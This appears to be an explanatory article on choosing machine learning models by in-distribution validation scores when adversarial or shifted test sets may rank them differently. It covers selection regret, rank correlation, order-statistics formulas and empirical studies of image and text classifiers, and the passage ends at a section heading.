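# Choosing a model on in-distribution validation results when adversarial tests may rank the candidates differently

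## What is model selection, and what is an adversarial test set?

Model selection is the step in which a developer chooses which of several machine learning models trained for the same task to keep. The usual method is to score every model on a validation set, made up of labelled examples that none of them saw in training, and keep the one that scores best. These examples normally come from the same collection as the training data, so they resemble it closely. An adversarial test set contains examples that people or programs wrote or selected to make models fail. A developer who runs an adversarial test after selecting a model sometimes finds that the choice was sound, and sometimes that a discarded model would have done far better.

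### Data splits and candidates

*Model Selection*, a set of lecture slides from University College Cork, describes the basic procedure. The practitioner shuffles the labelled data and splits it into three parts, for instance 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They train every configuration on the training set, measure each on the validation set, and choose the one with the lowest validation error. They then retrain that configuration on the training and validation sets together and measure it on the test set.

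The third part is needed because the winner's validation score is usually too high. When one model beats nineteen others, some of its lead is usually luck on those particular validation examples, so a fair estimate requires examples that played no part in the choice. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) applies this strictly. Its researchers ranked their models by cross-validation (a method for small datasets, in which each portion of the data takes a turn as the validation set), then froze the rankings before running a prespecified set of finalists once on the held-out data. Practice is often looser. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,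 because most papers had developed and tested their models on the same part of it.

Each of the trained models in the running is a candidate. Candidates may have different architectures or different training data, but they can also be near-twins:

- Two runs of the same recipe differ if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's initial weights and the order in which it meets the training examples.
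- A single run yields many candidates if the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive moments of training.
- Hyperparameters, the settings that the developer fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate, give as many candidates as there are settings to try.

A classifier also needs a decision threshold, the score above which it labels an input positive. Moving the threshold changes which inputs the classifier flags without any retraining, so the same weights at two thresholds behave like two candidates. The choice of threshold can also make comparisons between models less reliable. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on reading chest X-rays, measures of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones gave more consistent results across evaluation sets than F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold.

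*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies models that are trained on data from several sources and tested on a source not seen in training. It argues that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that, like any learning problem, it requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. Choosing a model on ordinary validation data assumes that the two are similar, and an adversarial test is designed to break that assumption.

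### Four kinds of evaluation data

Suppose the task is to label product reviews as positive or negative.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data and are collected in the same way. Here they would be reviews that the developer gathered with the training reviews and set aside at random, such as "The kettle arrived on time and works well." All other data are out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not anyone meant them to cause errors.

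Naturally shifted data are OOD data that nobody designed to be hard. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with such shifts, including tissue slides from a new hospital and photographs from new wildlife cameras. Its product-review dataset tests a model on reviewers who are absent from the training data. New people write differently, and that alone lowers accuracy. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. Its average accuracy was 74.7% on further reviews by users in the training data and 71.9% on reviews by new users. Accuracy for the worst-served user was 24% in the first group and 12% in the second.

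A static adversarial set is a fixed collection of examples chosen or written to mislead models, and every candidate is tested on the same examples. A review in such a set might read: "Everyone told me this kettle was rubbish. Two years on, I'd buy it again." A model that has learned to count unpleasant words will label it negative. Unpleasant words are a shortcut feature here, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Makers of these sets often test examples on one particular model, called the target model, and keep those it gets wrong, which can bias the comparison between candidates.

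An adaptive attack creates new test examples for each candidate instead of using a fixed list. A tester or a search program takes reviews that the candidate labels correctly and tries to reword them, keeping the meaning, so that the candidate gets them wrong. The candidate's score is the share of reviews that it still labels correctly when the search ends. That score depends on the effort put into the search as well as on the model, so a high score may only mean that the search was weak.

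### A two-model example

Model A scores 95% on the validation set and 60% on adversarial data. Model B scores 94% and 75%. A developer who chooses by validation accuracy picks Model A.

This is a ranking inversion, since A is ahead on one test and B on the other. Selection regret is the adversarial score of the best available candidate minus that of the candidate chosen. Here it is 75 − 60 = 15 points of adversarial accuracy, which the developer gave up for one point of validation accuracy. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity, stated in terms of loss, to grade methods for picking a model.

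If A instead scored 80% on the adversarial data and every other score stayed the same, the developer's rule would still select A, because the validation scores would not change. A would be the better model on both tests, so the regret would be zero. The developer can't distinguish the two cases from the validation scores.

Both occur in practice. *ROBAD* (2025) compares classifiers that spot malicious users from the sequence of their posts. Without an attack, a model called TIES had a slightly higher F1 than one called HRNN, 0.666 against 0.658. When the researchers added a machine-written post to the sequence, the order flipped, to 0.591 against 0.605 with one text generator and 0.581 against 0.628 with another. The paper's own model led without an attack, at 0.708, and still scored 0.700 under attack, so a developer with all three to choose from would have lost nothing by ignoring the attack.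 (Authors do tend to report results in which their own model leads.)

A training method can also raise both scores. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that score text, such as the reward models that grade a chatbot's answers during training. Many of the adversarial training methods it tests, which add attack examples to the training data, also lowered the loss on clean development data. Selection on clean data would then tend to favour the more robust model. Kay and colleagues review earlier work on shifted data in general and find cases where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost linearly, cases where the two are unrelated, and cases where they move in opposite directions.

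### Comparing whole rankings

With more than two candidates there are many pairs, and some may invert while others don't. A rank correlation condenses this into one number. The most common choice for this purpose is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of candidates and call a pair concordant if both tests put it in the same order, discordant if they disagree. Tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so, leaving ties aside,

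τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's tau ranges from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. The two-model example has only one pair, so tau is −1 in the first version and +1 in the second.

Tau and regret can diverge, and published results provide an example. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models that resist attack. It gives their accuracy on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the same photographs under AutoAttack, a standard battery of adaptive attacks that make tiny changes to the pixels. Four of these entries are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but they are not a representative sample of the leaderboard.

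| Leaderboard entry | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RodriguezMunoz2024, Swin-B | 79.1 | 53.1 |
| Mo2022, Swin-B | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| Singh2023, ConvNeXt-T | 73.4 | 50.1 |
| Salman2020, 50-2 | 70.5 | 40.0 |

Four of the six pairs are concordant. The two discordant pairs both involve the Mo2022 model, which is more accurate than Singh2023 and Salman2020 on clean photographs but less accurate than both under attack. Tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, a weak agreement. But the model with the best clean accuracy is also the most accurate of the four under attack, so selecting on clean accuracy has a regret of zero.

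Without that top model in the pool, Mo2022 wins on clean data by 1.9 points, and the regret becomes 50.1 − 38.8 = 11.3 points. Regret depends only on which candidate comes out on top and how it compares with the best alternative, while tau counts every pair equally, including pairs near the bottom that no developer would consider.

A high tau can also mislead. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines how language model rankings change when a benchmark keeps only some of its questions. With half the questions kept, tau was between 0.90 and 0.95 on all five benchmarks. But among pairs of models from different makers that had been within one percentage point of each other, between 31% and 47% changed places. Finalists in a model selection are very often that close. A swap alone doesn't show how much performance the wrong choice would lose,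 and the loss is small when the two models are nearly tied on both tests.

Different adversarial tests can also rank the same models differently, so there may be no single adversarial ranking to compare with the validation ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, measured adversarial robustness with two protocols, and the rank correlation between the results was 0.64.

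### Oracle selection

Computing regret requires an adversarial test result for every candidate, so validation scores alone are not enough. A developer who has those test results may be tempted to use them to choose the model, which is called oracle selection. Oracle selection is useful for comparison because it shows the best result that any selection rule could have achieved with the available candidates. It isn't a fair procedure, because the developer uses the same examples to choose the model and to evaluate it.

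Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included oracle selection in their experiments but limited how algorithms could use data from the test source. Each algorithm could consult those data 20 times, once for each hyperparameter setting, and could not use them to decide when to stop training. Even with these limits, they do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark. They also point out that its results can be too high, because the method has had access to the test distribution, or too low, because the limit on queries leaves fewer settings to choose from.

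*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) takes the test accuracy of the model the oracle picks, subtracts the test accuracy of the model in-distribution (ID) validation picks, and treats the gap as possible leakage of test information. On an adversarial test, this gap is the selection regret. Someone running a benchmark can read it as the most accuracy that peeking at the test data could have gained, while a developer can read it as the accuracy lost by choosing on ID data.

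### Lower scores and a changed order

The choice between candidates depends on how they rank, not on how far their scores fall, though reports of adversarial tests usually lead with the drop. Suppose model A is chosen because it scores 95% on validation and model B scores 94%. If A falls to 45% on the adversarial test and B to 44%, both may be unfit for use, but A was still the right choice. If A falls to 93% and B stays at 94%, the scores have barely changed, but B would have been the better choice by one point.

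Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and tested a decade's worth of classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking barely changed. The original leader, which had scored 82.9%, dropped to third, and the model that had been fourth became first. Both scored 72.2% on the new photographs, so a developer who had kept the original leader would have lost less than a tenth of a point of accuracy. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as the general pattern for image classifiers of that period, with rankings carrying over from one dataset to another but accuracies changing. The essay makes an exception for benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding weak models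 to the list can change the order at the top.

A small drop under attack can also be mistaken for a high score under attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers for scam text messages, concludes that higher performance on clean text does not imply greater robustness, partly because the network with the lowest clean F1 in its group also degraded the least under attack. That result compares drops, and a model that starts lower can drop less and still finish lower. A model that falls from 70% to 65% loses only five points, but it is still a worse choice under attack than the version of A that fell from 95% to 80%.

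## What adversarial performance should one expect from the validation winner?

A developer can't tell from validation scores alone whether the winner is also robust, but can work out what adversarial score to expect on average from three numbers: the number of candidates, the spread of their adversarial scores, and the correlation, r, between those scores and the validation scores. r is 1 when the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

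### Deriving the expected score

Suppose the k candidates are independent draws from the models a developer's training process could produce, and their validation and adversarial scores are jointly normal. Each set of scores then follows a bell curve, and the average adversarial score changes linearly with the validation score. Let the adversarial scores have mean m and standard deviation s.

Put the validation scores on a standard scale, so that z is the number of standard deviations by which a candidate exceeds the average. A candidate's adversarial score is then

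a = m + r·s·z + s·√(1 − r²)·u,

where u is a standard normal draw unrelated to z. The middle term is the part of the adversarial score that validation predicts, and the last term is everything else. A developer who picks the highest z learns nothing about u, so the winner's u is zero on average. The winner's z is the largest of k standard normal draws, and its expected value is e(k). So

expected adversarial score of the validation winner = m + r·s·e(k).

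Statisticians call the winner's adversarial score a concomitant, meaning the second score of an item ranked by its first. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives this result for any rank and credits it to David and Galambos.

The value of e(k) comes from an integral that software can evaluate numerically. It is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 1.97 for 25 and 2.51 for 100, so going from 10 candidates to 100 adds only about one standard deviation. The best candidate on the adversarial test has an expected score of m + s·e(k), since picking it amounts to selecting with r = 1. Subtracting the winner's score gives

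expected regret = (1 − r)·s·e(k).

For example, k = 25 candidates might average m = 70% on the adversarial test, with a standard deviation of s = 5 points. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of k draws is 2·e(k) standard deviations, or about 20 points here. If validation and adversarial scores have a correlation of r = 0.6, the validation winner averages 75.9% on the adversarial test and the best candidate averages 79.8%, a regret of 3.9 points. If r = −0.3, the winner averages 67.1%, which is worse than the 70% a developer would get on average by picking a candidate at random.

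| Candidates (k) | Best available (%) | Winner, r = 0.6 (%) | Winner, r = −0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 67.7 |
| 25 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 66.2 |

Training more candidates helps when r is positive and hurts when r is negative, but regret grows in both cases. With r = 0.6, regret rises from 3.1 points at 10 candidates to 5.0 at 100, because the best available model improves faster than the one the developer picks. A large regret therefore doesn't mean that selecting on validation data was worse than not selecting at all.

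These are averages over many selections, and any single selection can turn out quite differently. With r = 0.6 and 25 candidates, the winner's adversarial score has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points and falls below 70% roughly one time in twelve. With r = −0.3, the winner still scores above 70% a little over a quarter of the time, so one good outcome is weak evidence that validation was a good guide.

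The winner's rank on the adversarial test is also predictable. In *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) worked out the theory and tabulated expected ranks for the normal case. For 25 candidates, the validation winner's expected rank is approximately fifth when r = 0.6 and seventeenth when r = −0.3.

### The chance that a pair is inverted

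Pick two candidates at random. The difference between their validation scores and the difference between their adversarial scores also have correlation r. The pair is inverted if one difference is positive and the other negative, which has probability

arccos(r)/π.

This follows from geometry. Two standard normal variables with correlation r behave like a random point's positions measured along two directions separated by an angle of arccos(r). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Its two measurements have opposite signs only if it falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with angle arccos(r). Together the wedges fill arccos(r)/π of the circle, so that is the probability of opposite signs.

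The chance that a pair of candidates is inverted is about 30% at r = 0.6 and about 60% at r = −0.3. Even at r = 0.9, about one pair in seven is inverted. Kendall's tau averages 0.41 at r = 0.6 and −0.19 at r = −0.3. In the example above, picking the validation winner at r = 0.6 gained 5.9 points over a random pick, although a tau of 0.41 may look poor.

The chance that the lower-scoring of two candidates is more robust depends on the gap between their validation scores. With r = 0.6, that chance is about 40% when the gap is half a standard deviation and about 6% when it is three standard deviations.

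### Noise in the validation scores

So far r has described true validation accuracy, the score a candidate would get on an unlimited supply of in-distribution examples. Accuracy measured on a finite validation set has sampling error. With 1,000 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the candidates are seeds or checkpoints of the same recipe, their true accuracies may easily differ by less than that.

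*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) analyses the equivalent problem of ranking items by noisy measurements. If the true values have standard deviation σ and the measurement noise has standard deviation ε, the correlation between true and measured values is σ/√(σ² + ε²). If the noise is unrelated to robustness, the correlation between measured validation accuracy and adversarial accuracy is this factor multiplied by r, the correlation between true validation accuracy and adversarial accuracy.

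If true validation accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the factor is 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.95²), or about 0.47, which reduces an r of 0.6 to about 0.28. With 25 candidates, the winner then averages 72.7% on the adversarial test instead of 75.9%, and about 41% of random pairs are inverted. More than half of the gain from selection is lost because the validation set is too small to separate the candidates.

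A validation set of 10,000 examples would bring the winner back up to 75.1%. Training 100 candidates instead of 25, while keeping the 1,000 validation examples, would bring it to only 73.5%. In this example, a developer who can do either should label more validation data.

The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the noise in each candidate's score as independent. All the candidates answer the same questions, so a hard batch lowers all their scores together without changing their order. If the candidates share half of the noise variance, the effective correlation is 0.36 and the winner averages 73.5% on the adversarial test.

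When r is negative, validation noise raises the winner's expected adversarial performance because it moves the correlation closer to zero, so a more precise validation set would make the choice worse. With r = −0.3 and the same 1,000 examples, the winner averages 68.6%, compared with 67.1% without noise.

### The winner's curse

The same noise usually makes the winning validation score too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. This happens even if each candidate's score is a fair estimate of its accuracy before the developer compares them. If the 25 candidates in the noisy example have an average true validation accuracy of 90%, the winner will score about 92.1% but have a true accuracy of about 90.5%.

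The inflation is greatest when the candidates are equally good and luck alone decides the winner. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies this case in most detail. For normally distributed scores with independent noise, the expected inflation is the standard error multiplied by e(k), or 1.9 points for 25 equal candidates and 1,000 examples. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much validation data halves it. Real differences between candidates can only reduce the inflation, because a truly better model soon gains a lead too large for luck to reverse.

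The winner's curse doesn't necessarily mean that the developer chose badly. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, distinguish the inflated estimate from the loss caused by picking a worse model, which they call overfitting in selection. They fitted regression models to simulated datasets of 100 points, where at most one candidate contained a useful predictor. The inflation was negligible with two candidates, but with 100 they considered the estimates unsafe for choosing a model until the useful predictor's coefficient exceeded about 0.3. Yet in every case the chosen model predicted new data almost as well as the best candidate, because the candidates were so similar.

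That is less reassuring for adversarial performance, since candidates as close on validation as Models A and B in the earlier example can still perform very differently under attack.

The winner's curse can also inflate measurements of regret. The validation winner's adversarial score is a fair estimate if the developer didn't use adversarial data to choose it. But the "best available" candidate is chosen for its high score on the adversarial test, so that score tends to be too high. On 500 adversarial examples with accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points. Twenty-five candidates with the same true robustness and independent errors would then show an average regret of about 4 points, as much as the real regret in the worked example with r = 0.6. A reported regret of 4 points on a test this small could therefore be entirely noise.

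### Overfitting in model selection

Searching over many settings can increase a model's test error even when the test data come from the same distribution as the validation data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with kernel classifiers, which label a new point by its similarity to the training points. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned the hyperparameters step by step to reduce cross-validation error. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly, as the search fitted peculiarities of the sample.

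They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simpler version uses one scale setting for all the input features, and the flexible version uses a separate one for each. The flexible version includes the simpler one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had a lower average selection error (37.0 against 42.6) but a much higher average test error (22.8% against 16.7%). Anyone choosing between the two on selection error would have picked the version with about six points more test error, even though no adversary or shift was involved.

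The flexible version had the better average selection score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but on eight of those 11 its average test error was worse, sometimes by a tiny margin. On other datasets its test error was sometimes clearly lower, as on an image dataset where it cut the error from 3.0% to 2.2%.

Cawley and Talbot attribute the problem to the variance of the selection score rather than its bias. Scoring every candidate two points too high leaves the ranking intact, but a score that varies from sample to sample can reorder the candidates even if it is right on average. When they enlarged the validation set from 64 examples to 256, the chosen settings clustered much more closely around the true optimum, and fewer of the resulting models were bad.

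These datasets were small, and modern validation sets are often large enough to keep this kind of overfitting minor. When Recht and colleagues re-collected ImageNet, the ranking of models hardly changed, even after a decade of model selection on the same images. Adversarial regret, by contrast, remains even with unlimited validation data whenever r is below 1.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes one population of candidates and a linear relation between validation and adversarial scores. Real pools often violate these assumptions, most obviously when they mix training recipes. Suppose 12 candidates with ordinary training average 94% on validation and 60% on the adversarial test, while 12 with adversarial training average 90% and 75%. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.5 points for validation scores and 5 points for adversarial scores, and the correlation r between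 the two scores is 0.6.

Across the whole pool the correlation is about −0.73, and the formula predicts that the validation winner will average about 55% under attack. That is much too low. The winner will almost certainly come from the first group and be one of its more robust members, averaging 64.9%. Selecting on validation works well within each recipe but favors the wrong recipe, and a single correlation for the whole pool doesn't show either effect.

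Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run have almost the same weights, so 100 checkpoints are not 100 independent draws. Setting k = 100 in the formula therefore exaggerates both the benefit of selection and the regret.

The relation between the scores may also be curved. Adversarial accuracy could rise with validation accuracy among weak and average candidates, then level off or fall among the strongest. The correlation across the pool would be positive, but the developer chooses from the top end, where higher validation accuracy no longer goes with higher adversarial accuracy. The developer would need a scatter plot of the two scores to see this, because r alone would not show it.

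Scores near 0% or 100% don't fit a bell curve either. With m = 95% and s = 5 points, the formula gives the best of 25 candidates an adversarial accuracy of 104.8%. A strong attack may reduce most candidates' accuracy to nearly zero, and the few that keep some accuracy will then determine both s and r. Converting accuracies to log-odds before fitting the formula helps with moderately high or low scores, but not when most candidates score exactly zero.

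Heavy tails, where extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution, make e(k) unreliable. McLatchie and Vehtari found that differences between similar models tend to have a slightly heavy right tail, which determines the winner. They offer a diagnostic for pools of at least ten candidates. If it indicates that the tail has infinite variance, they recommend slower methods that repeat the whole selection on resampled data.

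### The connection to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, validation accuracy is the measure and adversarial accuracy is the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The formula corresponds to regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the correlation between measure and goal is less than perfect. The validation winner is e(k) standard deviations above average on validation but only r·e(k) above average on the adversarial test, or 1.97 and 1.18 respectively in the first worked example.

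*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. A developer who knows r can lower their expectations to 75.9% and won't be disappointed on average. But if r is positive and every validation score is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the candidates' order, so the developer still picks the same model. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) similarly says that an extra level of cross-validation can remove the winner's curse bias from the winner's score but can't stop the procedure from choosing a poor model.

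The curved relation described above is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches a range where the old correlation no longer holds. The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates causal Goodhart with answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length alone produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart refers to a system actively manipulating the measure used to judge it, and has little to do with adversarial test sets.

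A negative r is a more basic problem than any of these, because it means validation accuracy was a bad guide to robustness even before anyone used it to select a model.

With normally distributed scores and a positive r, stronger selection always helps on average, though by less than the validation scores suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on the tails of the distributions. If large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher stops helping the goal (the weak form of the law) or damages it (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) summarises earlier work as making the outcome depend on how thick the discrepancy's tail is compared with the goal's.

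A small change to the worked example has a similar effect. Suppose r is still 0.6, but one candidate in fifty was accidentally trained on copies of validation examples, which raises its validation score by five standard deviations and does nothing for its robustness. A pool of 10 has an 18% chance of containing such a model, and the validation winner averages 73.8% on the adversarial test. A pool of 100 has an 87% chance, and the average falls to about 72.4%, whereas the formula gives 77.5%. The larger pool does worse because its highest validation score probably belongs to a contaminated model.

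## How often do validation rankings carry over to shifted and adversarial data?

The calculations above assumed a value for the correlation r. Researchers have measured it, mostly on image classifiers, and found values from almost 1 to below 0. The correlation tends to be high when the shifted data are just newly collected data of the same general kind. Clean validation accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under attacks that alter the pixels, although robustness measured on ID data can be a good one.

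### The near-linear relation on natural shifts

The strongest evidence that rankings carry over comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of these models and their checkpoints. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and varied in hyperparameters, training data size and training length. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out in-distribution data against its accuracy on shifted data.

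Both axes use a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%. Raw accuracies stop at 100%, so a straight line through them can hold only over a limited range. The conversion makes the points easier to fit with a line. It can't change any ranking, because a higher accuracy always has a higher probit.

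The table gives R² (the square of r), the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for. The last column applies the arccos(r)/π formula from the previous section. That formula treats the scores as normally distributed, so the percentages are rough.

| Training data and shifted test | Models | R² | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), re-collected as CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 | 2% |
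| ImageNet, re-collected as ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 | 3% |
| Satellite images, tested on later years | 162 | 0.984 | 4% |
| Poses of rendered objects, tested on new textures | 39 | 0.975 | 5% |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 | 11% |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 24% |

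Tuning a model's settings, stopping its training earlier or giving it less data moved it along the line, with an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2 in each experiment. Miller and colleagues conjecture that every model with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 stays within one percentage point of the fitted curve on CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set. If they are right, the selection regret there can't exceed two points, because the validation winner is at most one point below the curve and any rival with a lower validation score is at most one point above a lower part of it.

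The line depends on what other data a model was trained on. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On the ImageNet shifts, two CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, were well above the line for ordinary classifiers. A developer choosing between a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier could therefore pick the classifier for its higher validation score and get lower accuracy on the shifted data.

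### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS, was the clearest natural exception. The task is to say whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted slides come from another hospital. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's slides. R² was 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the scatter. Stopping each run at its best ID validation score raised R² to 0.77, but the paper gives no explanation for the improvement.

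Artificial noise gave mixed results too. R² was 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs independently at each pixel. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that the noise at neighbouring pixels varied together as pixel values do in real images.

These exceptions did not involve adversaries, and the study contains little adversarial data. It leaves out one group of ImageNet tests, the consistency shifts, as "somewhat adversarial in nature". It does include ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. On that set, the study fits one line to models less accurate than the ResNet-50 and another to models more accurate than it. A bend like this doesn't change the ranking of the candidates as long as both lines rise, but a developer can't extrapolate from the weaker models to the stronger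 ones.

Miller and colleagues considered it already settled that the linear trend fails for attacks that make small, bounded changes to the pixels. Models with ordinary training usually have almost no robustness to such attacks, however accurate they are, but several special training methods provide a useful amount.

They also offer a simple mathematical model, and it helps explain why an adversary makes such a difference. Suppose two classes of data form round clouds in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. The probit accuracy of a linear classifier with weights θ is then θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Now let a shift scale the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also push the centres a distance β along some direction Δ, with opposite signs for the two classes. The new accuracy satisfies

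probit(OOD) = (α/γ)·probit(ID) + (β/(γσ))·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If nobody chose that direction with the classifiers in mind, it will be almost perpendicular to each of them when d is large, and θ·Δ/‖θ‖ will typically be about 1/√d in magnitude. In the simulation d was 100,000, so this is about 0.003. An adversary who knows one candidate's weights can choose a shift that makes θ·Δ/‖θ‖ equal to −1 for that candidate, over 300 times larger in magnitude, while a candidate with different weights suffers less. The second term can then outweigh the first and change the ranking.

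Real images and networks are much more complicated than this calculation, but it gives some reason to ask whether anyone chose the shift with knowledge of the candidate models, as well as how far scores fall.

### Inverse relations and the five patterns

Two years later, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues challenged the impression that the relation is nearly always positive. They started from four patterns that Wenzel and colleagues found in a large study of fine-tuned image models, and added a fifth that did not appear in that study. The right-hand column of the table below follows from the selection arithmetic in the previous section.

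| Pattern | Example | What choosing on validation achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Rising: better ID scores go with better OOD scores | Clip art to sketches | The winner is usually among the best |
| Vertical: similar ID scores, widely varying OOD scores | Sketches to photographs | Little better than a random pick |
| Flat: poor OOD scores at every ID score | Infographics to quick drawings | Little gain or loss, since every candidate does badly |
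| No clear trend | Wildlife photographs from one location to another | Unreliable, with possibly large regret |
| Falling: better ID scores go with worse OOD scores | Camelyon17, for part of the pool | Worse than a random pick |

Teney and colleagues attribute the vertical and trendless patterns to underspecification, in which the training task allows several solutions. They attribute the falling pattern to misspecification, in which improving the ID score lowers the OOD score. They expect the rising pattern under mild shifts, the others as shifts grow more severe, and the flat pattern under the most severe shifts. They call this ordering informal, and a developer can't use it to predict how severe a new shift will be.

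Their main experiment used ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained from different random seeds. The team retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). This produced 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary models.

They also trained last layers in groups of 24, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + 10 × (sum over all pairs of the dot products of their gradients).

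A gradient here shows which features would most change a layer's output. The penalty pushes the layers to depend on different features. The team chose a penalty weight of 10 and a group size of 24 because these values gave a wide range of in-distribution accuracies. Making one group for each ordinary model added 24,000 models.

Among the ordinary models from one pretrained network, OOD accuracy usually fell as the number of epochs increased and ID accuracy rose slightly. The effect was small, with close-up plots for a second set of shifted slides spanning only about two percentage points on each axis. The decline was obvious among the deliberately diverse models, whose OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell before ID accuracy reached its maximum.

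Differences between the ten pretrained networks were much larger. OOD accuracy ranged from 45% to 70% for one network and from 65% to 90% for another. For someone choosing among all 1,000 ordinary models on Camelyon17, the vertical pattern is therefore probably a bigger problem than the falling one. ID accuracy barely distinguishes the pretrained networks, and picking the wrong one would probably lower OOD accuracy more than training the last layer for too long.

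The team then tested five more datasets without the diversity penalty, using standard training and some common alternatives such as rebalancing the classes. They ran every experiment with ten seeds and recorded accuracy after each epoch. They count inverse correlations on four of the five:

- Scientific abstracts, which a small language model sorted into 172 subject categories, showed a clear trade-off between earlier and later papers, both within and across training methods.
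- Waterbirds, a synthetic set of bird pictures, showed it both for a fine-tuned network and for a linear classifier on frozen features.
- On online comments labelled as toxic or not, fine-tuned models showed a noticeable trade-off, but linear classifiers on frozen features showed almost none.
- Yearbook portraits from different decades gave a mostly positive relation, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

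The fifth dataset, on hospital readmissions, was mostly positive. The best models on both tests came from balancing the classes in the training data.

### Did earlier studies miss the inverse relation?

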